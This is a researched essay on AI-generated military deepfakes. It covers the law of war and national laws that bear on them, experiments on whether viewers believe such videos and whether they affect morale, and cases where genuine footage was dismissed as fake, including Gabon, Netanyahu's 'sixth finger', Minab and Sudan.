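Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention (1949) requires a state that holds prisoners of war to protect them from violence, intimidation, insults and "public curiosity". The drafters were thinking of captors who paraded prisoners through the streets. Mahnad (2022), a senior ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* that the rule now also covers publishing images, interrogation recordings and private letters on any channel. It protects prisoners' dignity and safety, because people at home may punish a soldier or his family for his surrender.

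The Convention does not let a prisoner give up this protection, even if he seems happy to appear on camera, because his wellbeing depends entirely on the enemy. Generator providers' own rules, by contrast, would normally allow a video once the person had agreed.

A captor may still release material that identifies a prisoner if he has gone missing and publicity is in his vital interest, or if there is a public interest in his identity, for instance because prosecutors want him. Images of humiliating treatment may help expose war crimes, but publishers should hide the victims' faces.

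A deepfake of a real prisoner fits the rule fairly well. *POWs in the Age of the Internet*, by Kallberg, Arnold and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, describes how a captor might make one. Interrogators ask the same trivial, seemingly pointless questions day after day until they have enough video and audio to fake the prisoner denouncing the war. The public then sees him collaborating, although he refused to. Kallberg and colleagues conclude that publishing such a video would appear to break Article 13. They are less sure about a captor who shows deepfakes to the prisoners themselves, for example to persuade them that their side has lost. Article 17 forbids coercion during questioning, but states disagree about whether lying counts as coercion.

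Article 13 almost certainly doesn't protect people who do not exist. The Convention defines prisoners of war as persons who have fallen into the power of the enemy, and none of the "Delta Force" captives in the March 2026 images had. The rule protects individual captives, so it would not cover such pictures even if they humiliated every American soldier. Some specialists already find the ICRC's reading of the article too broad. David Wallace and Shane Reeves note in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that the legal scholar Sean Watts has urged caution about the ICRC's expansive interpretation of "public".

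According to Wallace and Reeves, Ukraine appears to have violated Article 13 in January 2025 by releasing genuine videos of two captured North Koreans, because the men were identifiable and could face severe punishment at home. Oddly, a state that published fake images of prisoners who do not exist would probably not violate it, even though that state would be lying.

Article 13 can also apply when an image is only partly fake. Putting a captured soldier's face on a generated body still exposes a real prisoner. Article 13 doesn't apply if the face belongs to a free soldier, because he is not in enemy hands. Some posts about Pokrovsk mixed AI clips with older photographs of real prisoners, who were still protected.

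An army could break another rule with a video of invented prisoners. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023), legal advisers at the ICRC, write in *Foghorns of war* that it is illegal to threaten to kill, torture or ill-treat captured or wounded soldiers, or to announce that no surrender will be accepted. A generated video of an execution, sent to enemy troops as a warning, could be such a threat even though the victim is invented, because the soldiers who receive it are real.

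### Where the lawyers disagree

The sharpest disagreement concerns civilians. The Protocol forbids acts or threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha think hacking a network to broadcast false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if the aim is to keep people in terror or drive them from their homes. The faked Putin address of June 2023, which announced an invasion and an evacuation, comes close to this, though nobody has established who was behind it.

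Völkerrechtsblog considers a deepfake in which a president discusses an imminent nuclear strike, posted to cause panic in two countries. The deepfake would be lawful under the Tallinn Manual's approach, since panic alone does not count as foreseeable injury. Jensen and Crockett think a faked nuclear warning could violate the ban on terror. Eifuku takes a middle position, arguing that false information is almost never an "attack" because it works on people's minds and has no physical force. But using it to lure civilians into a minefield may break the separate duty to protect them.

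The ICRC's advisers accept that the law of war has no rule protecting the truth. It permits an army to influence enemy civilians, and even to urge them to oppose their own side. The advisers object to fakes that put people in danger. They also say that an army must not encourage others to break the law of war, which would rule out a deepfake of a commander ordering his men to kill prisoners.

Commentators disagree about whether the existing law is enough. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* accepts such operations, on the principle that international law permits what it does not prohibit, and looks for ways to reduce the harm. Just Security's *Protecting the information space in times of armed conflict* argues that, given the scale of modern disinformation, lawyers should revisit the assumption that everything short of perfidy is allowed. Allen, in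 *Deepfake Fight*, worries that a poorly regulated technology could erode faith in the law. Jensen and Crockett suggest that states could ban publicly circulated deepfakes in war altogether.

Armies are unlikely to accept a complete ban, because they have always used ruses and expect their enemies to do the same. A narrower rule against faking prisoners would require them to give up little and would close the most obvious gap in the law.

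Even fewer rules apply before a war begins. Hitoshi Nasu explains in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* that international law forbids states to use coercion to interfere in each other's affairs, but ordinary propaganda rarely amounts to coercion. A state that fakes an attack and invades in response gains no right of self-defence, because that right requires a real attack. However, this principle helps the victim only after the invasion has begun.

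### Labels for the viewer: the EU and India

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. For obvious satire or fiction, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Providers of AI tools must also mark the output in a form that software can read, though EU lawmakers agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

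EU law counts an invented soldier as a deepfake, so the duty to label deepfakes covers invented soldiers as well as fakes of real generals. The duty has two large exceptions. It doesn't bind people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist who posts a fake weeping conscript doesn't have to label it, but someone who runs such an account as a business does. The Act also doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which makes foreign defence ministries the most clearly exempt makers of fake soldiers.

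India puts more of the burden on platforms. Its amended information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover synthetic audio and video that viewers would probably take for a real person or event. Providers of tools that generate such content must label the output and embed identifying data in it. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. The rules also target synthetic content that deceptively misrepresents a person's words or conduct, such as a fake of India's army chief admitting losses, or an event, such as an invented surrender.

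Platforms in India must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice. That speed would help in a case like the Chaudhry video of May 2025, which reached newspapers within a day. But three hours is very little time to judge whether battlefield footage is false, and a platform that risks losing its legal immunity has a strong incentive to delete the footage before checking it.

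### Posing as an officer: the United States

Under section 912 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who pretends to be a federal officer or employee, and either acts as one or uses the pretence to obtain money or something else of value, faces up to three years in prison. This fits the caller who used a copy of Marco Rubio's voice in 2025. The statute does not mention AI, but it applies whichever tool the impostor uses, because the crime is the pretence.

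The law is a poor fit for public videos because someone who posts a deepfake of a general makes him appear to speak but does not necessarily claim to be him. Jessica Foster, the invented soldier with a million followers, might be an easier case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Barnow* (1915) that the pretended office need not exist, and whoever ran her account sought paying subscribers in her name. A prosecutor would still have to find that person, who may be abroad.

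When the United States is at war, another provision, section 2388, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for false reports made with the intent to interfere with the armed forces or help the enemy. It would fit a faked order to mutiny better than the impersonation law does, though lawyers could dispute whether an undeclared war counts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It would cover a pornographic deepfake of a servicewoman but not a fake video of her deserting. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in the House in November 2025, proposed heavier fines for using AI to impersonate federal officials.

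### The army's image: China

In February 2025, ten Chinese state and military bodies, including the internet regulator and the Central Military Commission's political department, jointly issued measures on military information online, which took effect on 1 March. Jiang (2025) reports in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily, that the measures' 30 articles encourage content that celebrates the army's history and heroic deeds. They ban content that distorts that history, defames heroes and martyrs, reveals secrets or sows discord between the army and the people. The regulator cited false military information and leaked secrets as reasons for the measures.

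Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued Administrative Measures for the Dissemination of Military Information* summarises China's bans on misinformation and on content that undermines the army's reputation. Neither it nor Jiang's account mentions AI, but the bans apply however the content is made. China also has a general rule, in force since September 2025, that AI-generated material must carry a label.

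The authorities have since used their powers against AI videos. *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (Global Times, 2026) reports a list of cases that a Chinese military media account published on 9 June 2026. Some were deceptive: one account posted a generated war correspondent "reporting from the front line", while others invented a pregnant widow mourning a husband who died on duty, or used a made-up military story to sell children's supplements that supposedly increase height. Others were merely disrespectful, such as videos of soldiers dancing provocatively with their merit certificates and spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesperson and a well-known female pilot. Global Times said the accounts had been penalised "in accordance with the law", but did not name the law or the penalties.

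| Law | What it mainly protects | Does it cover an invented soldier? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Geneva Convention, Article 13 | The prisoner | No | Fakes of people who are free or do not exist |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The viewer | Yes | Private hobbyists and military users |
| India's 2026 rules | The viewer and the person depicted | Yes | Platforms must judge quickly |
| US section 912 | The authority of federal office, and the people an impostor deceives | Only if someone poses as him | Most public videos |
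| China's 2025 measures | The reputation of the army and the Party's control of it | Yes | Accurate criticism is also at risk |

### The objection to protecting an army's reputation

China's approach handles fakes of invented soldiers better than the others do. Labeling a fake doesn't help the unit the soldier appears to belong to. If the army can act on its own behalf, it has a reason to take action against the fake.

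A true video can damage an army's reputation more than a false one. *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports that the Chinese measures also ban denigrating the Communist Party's "absolute leadership" over the army, suggesting that the army should belong to the state instead, and inciting veterans to hold illegal protests. The analysis links the measures partly to real embarrassments, such as corruption among senior officers. Under such rules, a soldier who posts a genuine complaint about his commander may be in as much danger as someone who generates a fake one.

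A ban that covers only false statements can still be used to punish criticism when the government decides what is false, as in Russia. Since March 2022, Russia's criminal code has punished "knowingly false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin under this law to eight and a half years for discussing the killings of civilians in Bucha.

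American courts have rejected laws that protect the military's image. Federal law once let actors wear a military uniform only "if the portrayal does not tend to discredit that armed force." Daniel Schacht was convicted for wearing one in a street play against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1970 because the condition allowed praise of the military but punished criticism. In 2012 the court also struck down a law against lying about military medals. Congress replaced it with a law that covers only lies told to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

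A law against fake soldiers could follow the same pattern. It could punish anyone who knowingly passes off generated footage of a current war as real in order to defraud people or disrupt military operations, without mentioning the army's honour. Such a law would allow the spoof of the Chinese spokesperson but might still cover the fake war correspondent. Prosecutors would still have to prove the maker's intent, which is difficult when the maker is anonymous.

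## Do viewers believe the videos, and does it change morale?

Many people believe fake videos, and a fake can lower their opinion of the person in it even when they suspect it isn't real. It is unknown whether videos of fake soldiers and commanders have weakened any army's morale. Published experiments have mostly shown fake videos of politicians to civilians and asked for their opinions within minutes or days.

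Discussions of the danger often fail to distinguish four outcomes: seeing a fake, believing it, changing an attitude because of it, and changing behavior, for instance by deserting, refusing to enlist or no longer backing a war. A Ukrainian woman who comes across the video of the weeping conscript may scroll past after two seconds. She may watch it, believe it is real and think no differently about the war, because she already knew that some conscripts are frightened. Even if she loses confidence in the army, she may still drive her son to the recruitment office.

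### Who saw them?

People usually cite view counts as evidence that the videos matter. Euromaidan Press lists 557,000 views for a TikTok clip of an invented rabbi talking about Ukrainian draft dodgers, posted six days before the soldier video that passed 915,000 views. These counts measure how many times a platform played a clip. One person can play it several times, and some of the accounts may be automated.

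View counts also don't show where the viewers live, which matters for morale. Only eight of the 21 fake soldier videos in NBC News' *Ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray Ukrainian soldiers in peril* had soldiers speaking Ukrainian, and some had subtitles in other languages. A clip with a million views in Hungary and Spain might affect support for aid, but it can't lower the morale of soldiers at Pokrovsk who never saw it.

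A high view count may make a fake video more convincing. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, describes an experiment in which participants found a video more credible when it appeared to have more views. Buying views from a bot farm may therefore make viewers more likely to believe a fake.

Researchers can use surveys to find out who saw the fake videos. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, polled people about AI campaign videos a few weeks before the country's April 2026 election. There seems to be no published equivalent that asks Ukrainians about the fake soldier videos.

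### Can people tell that a video is fake?

People are bad at spotting generated faces in still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine earlier studies that measured this, and in many of them untrained viewers did about as well as guessing. Results for video vary much more. *Is this real?* (January 2026) cites average accuracy between 58 and 89 percent, depending on the study.

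Recent experiments fall in the middle of that range. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 79 percent of the real videos and 72 percent of the deepfakes. They were equally confident when judging real and fake footage, so their confidence did not show which judgments were wrong. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged the same kind of material twice, with feedback on their mistakes in between. Accuracy on one set of videos rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent, but participants still rated their own ability about 12 points too high.

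*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that human evaluators outperformed automatic detectors on newer deepfakes. The evaluators were almost always right when they called a video fake, but they missed about 29 percent of the fakes.

All of these people knew that some of the videos might be fake. People scrolling through TikTok get no such warning, so they probably do worse. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that accuracy can stay close to chance in conditions like those online. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found in three studies that visible distortions and deepfake artefacts make a video less credible, but generators are producing fewer of these flaws.

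Soldiers may be harder to fool than these participants were, at least about their own army. A Ukrainian soldier noticed that the weeping conscript's headset cable looked wrong, which few viewers in Germany would have done. None of the experiments tested whether military experience helps people spot fakes.

### Is a fake video more convincing than a fake story?

The best-known test used fakes from 2020. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with a professional actor and industry partners to invent scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren. They showed some Americans a newsfeed containing one of these scandals as a video, an audio clip, a text story or a comedy-style impersonation. Others saw a campaign attack ad or nothing false.

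Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. A deepfake video convinced 42 percent of those who saw it that a fabricated scandal about Elizabeth Warren was real, compared with 44 percent for audio and 42 percent for text. The video made people dislike Warren slightly more than the audio or text did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

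In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. They did best with the most sensational one, with 89 percent spotting a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Only 21 percent spotted a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan. The 2022 surrender video of Zelensky, which viewers ridiculed, was more like the sensational Trump fake. Videos of a tired private complaining about food are more like the Clinton clip, so invented soldiers may be more believable than faked presidents even if the videos are no better made.

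Later studies disagree about whether video has an advantage:

- Ching and colleagues found only six studies, among those published up to April 2024, that compared deepfakes with other formats. In two of them participants rated deepfakes as more credible than text, in two they did not, and in two deepfakes created no more false memories than text did.
- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with older editing techniques did as much damage as those made with AI.
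- PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that presented false stories about two party leaders as audio, video or text. The deepfakes fooled people but did not clearly beat the plain text.
- *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) is the closest to the subject of war, because it measured foreign policy preferences. An AI-generated video moved emotions and opinions no more than a long written account did, and slightly less than a written account with AI images. All three had more effect than a short text.

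Barari and colleagues' result has held up fairly well, with Dan's as the main exception. It is not reassuring, because a text that deceives four people in ten is dangerous too. These comparisons also leave out genuine videos of exhausted Ukrainians, which are easy to find and compete with the fakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a generated soldier discourages viewers more than a real one.

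### Can a fake change attitudes without being believed?

Deepfakes can affect viewers, at least for a few days. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. The researchers questioned participants at the start, two days later and three days after that.

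In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that most participants found deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician. A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. If the same happens with commanders, the 2023 deepfake of General Zaluzhny calling for a coup could have reduced some of the goodwill toward him among Ukrainians who knew it was fake.

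Other results from the experiment suggest that these effects are limited. Americans who watched the deepfake of Pelosi defending the riot thought worse of her but did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Most of the damage to both politicians had faded by the end of the week. But Americans who saw the video twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, which is a reason to worry about accounts that post a new video of a weeping soldier every day.

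Ching and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message after forgetting why they distrusted it. Hameleers' results show no sign of this, though a week may be too short for it to appear.

The experiment also casts some doubt on prebunking. Participants who read general advice on spotting fabricated news before watching the video reacted almost exactly like those who had not. Ukraine's March 2022 warning was about one particular fake, so it is not directly comparable to this general advice.

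Unlike Pelosi and Buma, the invented soldiers have no reputation to lose, so any damage would have to fall on the army, the government or the war, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### From attitude to conduct

None of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed measured real-life behaviour. At most, they asked people whether they would share a video. Dan went further by asking about voting, but people often don't do what they say they will do, and voting is a much smaller decision than deserting.

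Taiwan's defence ministry think tank, INDSR, had some respondents read excerpts from the island's civil defence handbook and others read an unrelated text. According to Pacific Forum, an American research institute, those who read the handbook were more willing to pause and check messages that called for immediate and drastic action. The effect varied by type of message. Respondents answered a questionnaire in peacetime, so it is unclear what they would do if they received a message on their phones telling them to surrender.

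There is very little data from people living through a war. In Sudan, supporters of the army spread a false story that the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, was dead. In a survey reported in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), about a third of respondents said the news had made them happy. A false report about a commander can evidently affect people's feelings, but respondents were recalling an emotion, and the survey doesn't show whether anyone fought harder, enlisted or went home as a result. Reality Defender, a detection company, describes an experiment with experienced war planners, but it tested their decisions rather than their morale.

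### Comments and official statements

Comments under the videos suggest that some viewers believed them, provided at least a few of the commenters were real people writing sincerely. Aleksei Gubanov, the streamer whose face appeared on several fake conscripts, told NBC that tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of users had offered condolences to the soldiers and directed anger at Ukraine's leaders. That figure is his own estimate.

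The comments can't show what share of viewers were convinced, because most people never comment and those who doubt a video may move on. Propagandists can also write comments or pay for them. A commenter who blames Zelensky for the conscript's tears may have blamed him for years, so a researcher would need to know what that person thought before the video to detect a change of mind. Large collections of posts have the same weakness. The Irish research centre Lero studied close to 5,000 tweets for *First ever study of wartime deepfakes reveals their impact on news media*, but the tweets record how people talked about deepfakes, not how deepfakes affected them.

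Officials and security companies usually describe what the videos' makers want. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation told NBC that AI content meant to undermine public trust and international support had increased significantly over the past year. According to Euronews (2026), Francesco Cavalli, the founder of Sensity, said that the videos aim to weaken morale and that their real danger is that they can "gradually erode trust in what people see". Both know the material well, but neither offered a measurement of morale, and both have reasons to take the threat seriously in public. Ukraine's army may have surveys of its own troops that it doesn't want Russia to read.

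Advocates for US military families described anxiety to PolitiFact, but fear among parents at home is a different outcome from whether soldiers keep fighting.

### What Ukrainians told pollsters

In its report on the videos, NBC cited two figures from the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS): about 75 percent of Ukrainians categorically rejected Russia's peace terms, and 62 percent would endure the war for as long as it takes. The 75 percent comes from interviews between 26 November and 13 December 2025, after the first wave of videos of weeping soldiers. The final figures for that survey were 74 percent against the plan and 62 percent ready to endure, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians ready to endure war as long as needed, survey shows* (2026). KIIS had also found 75 percent against the plan in September, before the wave, according to Ukrinform's *Three-quarters of Ukrainians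 say Russian peace plan is categorically unacceptable*.

Opinion moved much more in 2026. Re: Russia, an analysis website, reported that 65 percent of Ukrainians were ready to endure the war at the end of January. Aris (2026) reported in *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* that the share fell to 48 percent in April and recovered by August. The share was still high in October, and Mukhina (2026) reported in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* that it had risen as Washington eased sanctions on Russia and cut back the intelligence it gave Ukraine. The latest survey, of 1,026 people between 21 November and 2 December 2026, found that the share had dropped to 55 percent (Grushetskyi, *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*).

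| Survey | Ready to endure the war as long as necessary |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 62% |
| Late January 2026 | 65% |
| April 2026 | 48% |
| 20 July to 3 August 2026 | 61% |
| October 2026 | 62–63% |
| 21 November to 2 December 2026 | 55% |

Attributing the drops to the fakes would be a mistake. The share recovered between April and August, even though the soldier video with 915,000 views appeared in May. Anton Grushetskyi, who runs KIIS, suggests that the latest drop may reflect Russian attacks on civilians, political events at home and abroad, and the start of a winter with power cuts. Much of that drop came from people becoming unsure, a group that grew from 11–13 percent to 18 percent. Opposition to giving up the rest of the Donbas in exchange for security guarantees stayed at 61 percent.

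Steady poll figures don't prove that the videos had no effect, either. Polls reflect everything that has happened to people, and Russian missile strikes may have hardened opinion while the videos softened it. The 75 percent might have been slightly higher without the videos.

The KIIS surveys would also miss small effects. Each has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change between two surveys must reach nearly 6 points before it clearly exceeds chance. If one Ukrainian in ten saw the fake soldiers, and willingness to endure fell by 10 points among them, the national figure would fall by one point, too little for a survey of this size to detect.

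The poll is also poorly suited to reaching the people who matter most for military morale. KIIS calls random mobile numbers in government-held territory, and a soldier under fire is unlikely to answer. The poll excludes Ukrainians who left the country after the invasion began, and it can't measure support among Poles or Germans, whom some of the videos address. KIIS's sociologists also caution that wartime patriotism encourages people to give socially approved answers. Some discouraged respondents may therefore say they will endure.

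Taiwan also faces a large volume of propaganda with no visible result. Its intelligence officials recorded 2.3 million pieces of disinformation about relations with China in 2025, but a long-running university survey shows no discernible shift in attitudes to independence or unification since 2024. Taipei Times (2026) calls the effect of China's campaign unclear, and the Ukrainian polls are best read the same way.

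### A study that could measure morale

An army could test whether these videos change morale by running an experiment on soldiers in training, away from the front. Researchers would randomly assign whole companies rather than individual soldiers, because soldiers in the same company talk and show each other their phones. Some companies would watch AI-generated videos of soldiers from their own army describing collapse and useless commanders. Others would read the same complaints as text, watch genuine footage of exhausted troops, or watch something unrelated. Researchers would need the text and genuine footage to tell whether a drop in morale came from the use of AI or from the complaints themselves.

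To measure any effect on morale, researchers would ask personnel about their trust in commanders, confidence in their unit and willingness to fight, once before they see the videos, again the day after and again a month later. They would then compare the answers with records of conduct, such as absence without leave, transfer requests and contract renewals. They should publish their plan in advance, so that they can't search dozens of outcomes for one that happened to change.

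Such a study would have to be large. If 60 percent of soldiers normally say they trust their commanders, researchers would need about 1,500 individually assigned soldiers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point fall. Assigning whole companies would require more soldiers, because those who serve together tend to give similar answers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a company and *ρ* measures how alike its members' answers are. With 100 soldiers per company and a modest *ρ* of 0.02, the sample roughly triples, to about 45 companies in each group. Four groups would take about 18,000 soldiers. Detecting a 2-point fall would take about six times as many.

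For an experiment that shows soldiers fake videos, ethics would be a harder problem than sample size. Researchers ought to tell soldiers promptly that the videos were fake, but then a follow-up a month later would measure the effect of videos the soldiers know are fake. Delaying the explanation would leave thousands of soldiers believing a lie about their own army.

Randomising which units are trained to recognise fakes would be safer than randomising which units are shown them. Every unit is already exposed to whatever fakes are circulating, so an army could train some units now and the rest three months later, and compare their morale in the meantime. Higher morale in the trained units would suggest that the fakes had been lowering it, although training might also raise morale for other reasons. Finding no difference could mean either that the fakes are harmless or that the training doesn't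 work.

No army or university appears to have published a study of whether viewers believe these videos or whether the videos change morale. The closest is Hameleers' week-long experiment, in which civilians watched videos of politicians. An army that found its soldiers easy to demoralise would have reason to keep the result secret.

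## What happens when genuine footage is taken for a fake?

People who know that anyone can fake a video may start to doubt real ones. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. For instance, a general caught on camera admitting to a massacre might say that the enemy made the video with AI. Sometimes viewers reject a real video without being lied to, because it looks odd or they would prefer it to be false. Doubts about real videos have spread before a coup attempt and during two wars. In experiments, false claims of fakery have helped politicians when a scandal was reported in writing, but results are mixed when it was shown on video.

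### A sick president in Gabon

Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and did not appear in public for months. His government released a few pictures and a silent video, and the vice-president did not confirm the stroke until 9 December, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). On 31 December Gabonese broadcasters showed a New Year's address that Bongo had recorded in Rabat, Morocco. His face was stiff, his speech sounded unfamiliar, and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, called the address a deepfake.

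On 7 January 2019 soldiers led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang attempted a coup, which failed.

The video of Bongo was probably real. Hany Farid told Mother Jones that something looked wrong but he could not be sure. The detection company Deeptrace thought it was not a deepfake, but was not certain either. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding the president's condition, still believed that the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain his appearance. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* says that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

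There is good evidence that the video contributed to the coup attempt. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls it one of the triggers, and Mother Jones reports that the soldiers cited its oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president. The evidence that the deepfake rumour contributed is much weaker. According to Democracy Chronicles, the soldiers said they were unhappy with the leadership of a president who was recovering from a stroke. Soldiers who thought the video was genuine could have made the same complaint, because it showed a visibly ill president. ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) therefore goes too far in saying that a suspected deepfake "nearly toppled the government".

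The government's secrecy had also given people reason to distrust whatever it released. Under the constitution, if Bongo was unfit to serve, the president of the Senate would take over and an election would follow within 60 days. His family had held power since 1967, and critics thought the ruling party wanted time to choose a candidate.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press conference of the war, by video link. In one blurry frame, the edge of his palm looked like a sixth finger, which was once a common mistake in AI images. Rumours that Iran had killed him were already circulating, and many people concluded that Israel was using a deepfake to hide his death. One X post about the finger had nearly five million views, according to an AFP report in the *Oman Observer*, *What's real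 anymore?* (2026).

Netanyahu replied with more videos. In one posted on 15 March from a café outside Jerusalem, he held up both hands and joked that he was "dead" for coffee, Hebrew slang for being crazy about it. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, reported that Reuters had matched the interior to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photos and videos the café had posted. Doubters said the coffee should have spilled and the till showed the year 2024. The next day he posted an outdoor scene, and they said his ring seemed to vanish. On 17 March he appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said Trump had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was all right. Some people then compared Netanyahu's ears with old photographs.

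The experts largely agreed that the Netanyahu in the videos was real. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the café video. Researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from analyzing the videos but established that the till showed a date in 2026 (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). The human rights group Witness sent the café video to three independent teams, and none found significant evidence of manipulation (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

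The tools that ordinary users consulted often gave the wrong answer. In replies to X users, Grok labeled both the press conference and the café video as fake. One detection tool rated the café video as 96.9 percent AI-generated. X's Community Notes put a warning on the outdoor video because of the ring. Someone who tried to check the videos could easily have become more convinced that Netanyahu was dead.

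Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, a count that presumably includes jokes and debunkings. Some of the spread may have been organised. All Israel News' *The AI wars* cites Cyabra's finding that pro-Iranian networks posted identical videos and captions in synchronised bursts.

The doubters also had some grounds for suspicion. Netanyahu had visited towns, a hospital and military bases during the war with little or no press access, and his office had distributed the footage. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the lab had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. The best evidence that he was alive therefore came from people outside his office, such as the café's owners and the Reuters journalists who checked their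 pictures.

### The school at Minab

In more serious cases from the same war, people dismissed genuine evidence of deaths. On 28 February a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani of Witness said that opposition media and Iranians abroad had called verified pictures of the casualties AI-generated or recycled, arguing that the light was too good or that a scene looked like a performance.

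An official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated, which gave people who wanted to deny the deaths a real example of fakery to cite. Trump also wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the footage. He was right that such fakes existed, but he named no particular video, so his claim encouraged people to doubt real footage too.

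Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said that the fakes had slowed his investigators without changing their conclusions. Organisations that save videos for possible war crimes trials must now show that the footage is authentic, as well as where and when it was filmed.

### What Sudanese commenters said

Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* compares how people on X responded to a fake recording and a real one that its subject called fake. The researcher, Eilaf Mohamed, collected roughly the hundred most-liked comments under each post and sorted them by whether the commenter trusted the post and why.

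The fake recording, from March 2024, seemed to capture al-Burhan and a deputy planning attacks on civilians. An Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted it as real. Of 106 comments, 82.1 percent expressed distrust and 9.4 percent expressed trust. Only 10.3 percent of the reasons the sceptics gave concerned AI. The most common reason, at 37 percent, was distrust of Gould. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what al-Burhan seemed to be ordering.

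The real recording, from 2023, captured the politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussing the 2018 revolution and its leaders in embarrassing terms. Ardol said AI had made it, a clear attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. Of 105 comments, 91.4 percent rejected his statement and 1.9 percent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. Others said Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

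In a third case, many people, rather than a single liar, dismissed genuine footage as fake. Supporters of Sudan's army had spread a false story that the rival commander Hemedti, one of the two most powerful commanders in the country, was dead. They explained away new footage of him as the work of AI, a twin or even a humanoid robot. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, 378 people said they had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour. Only 52.6 percent of them believed it was real, and the rest doubted it or were unsure.

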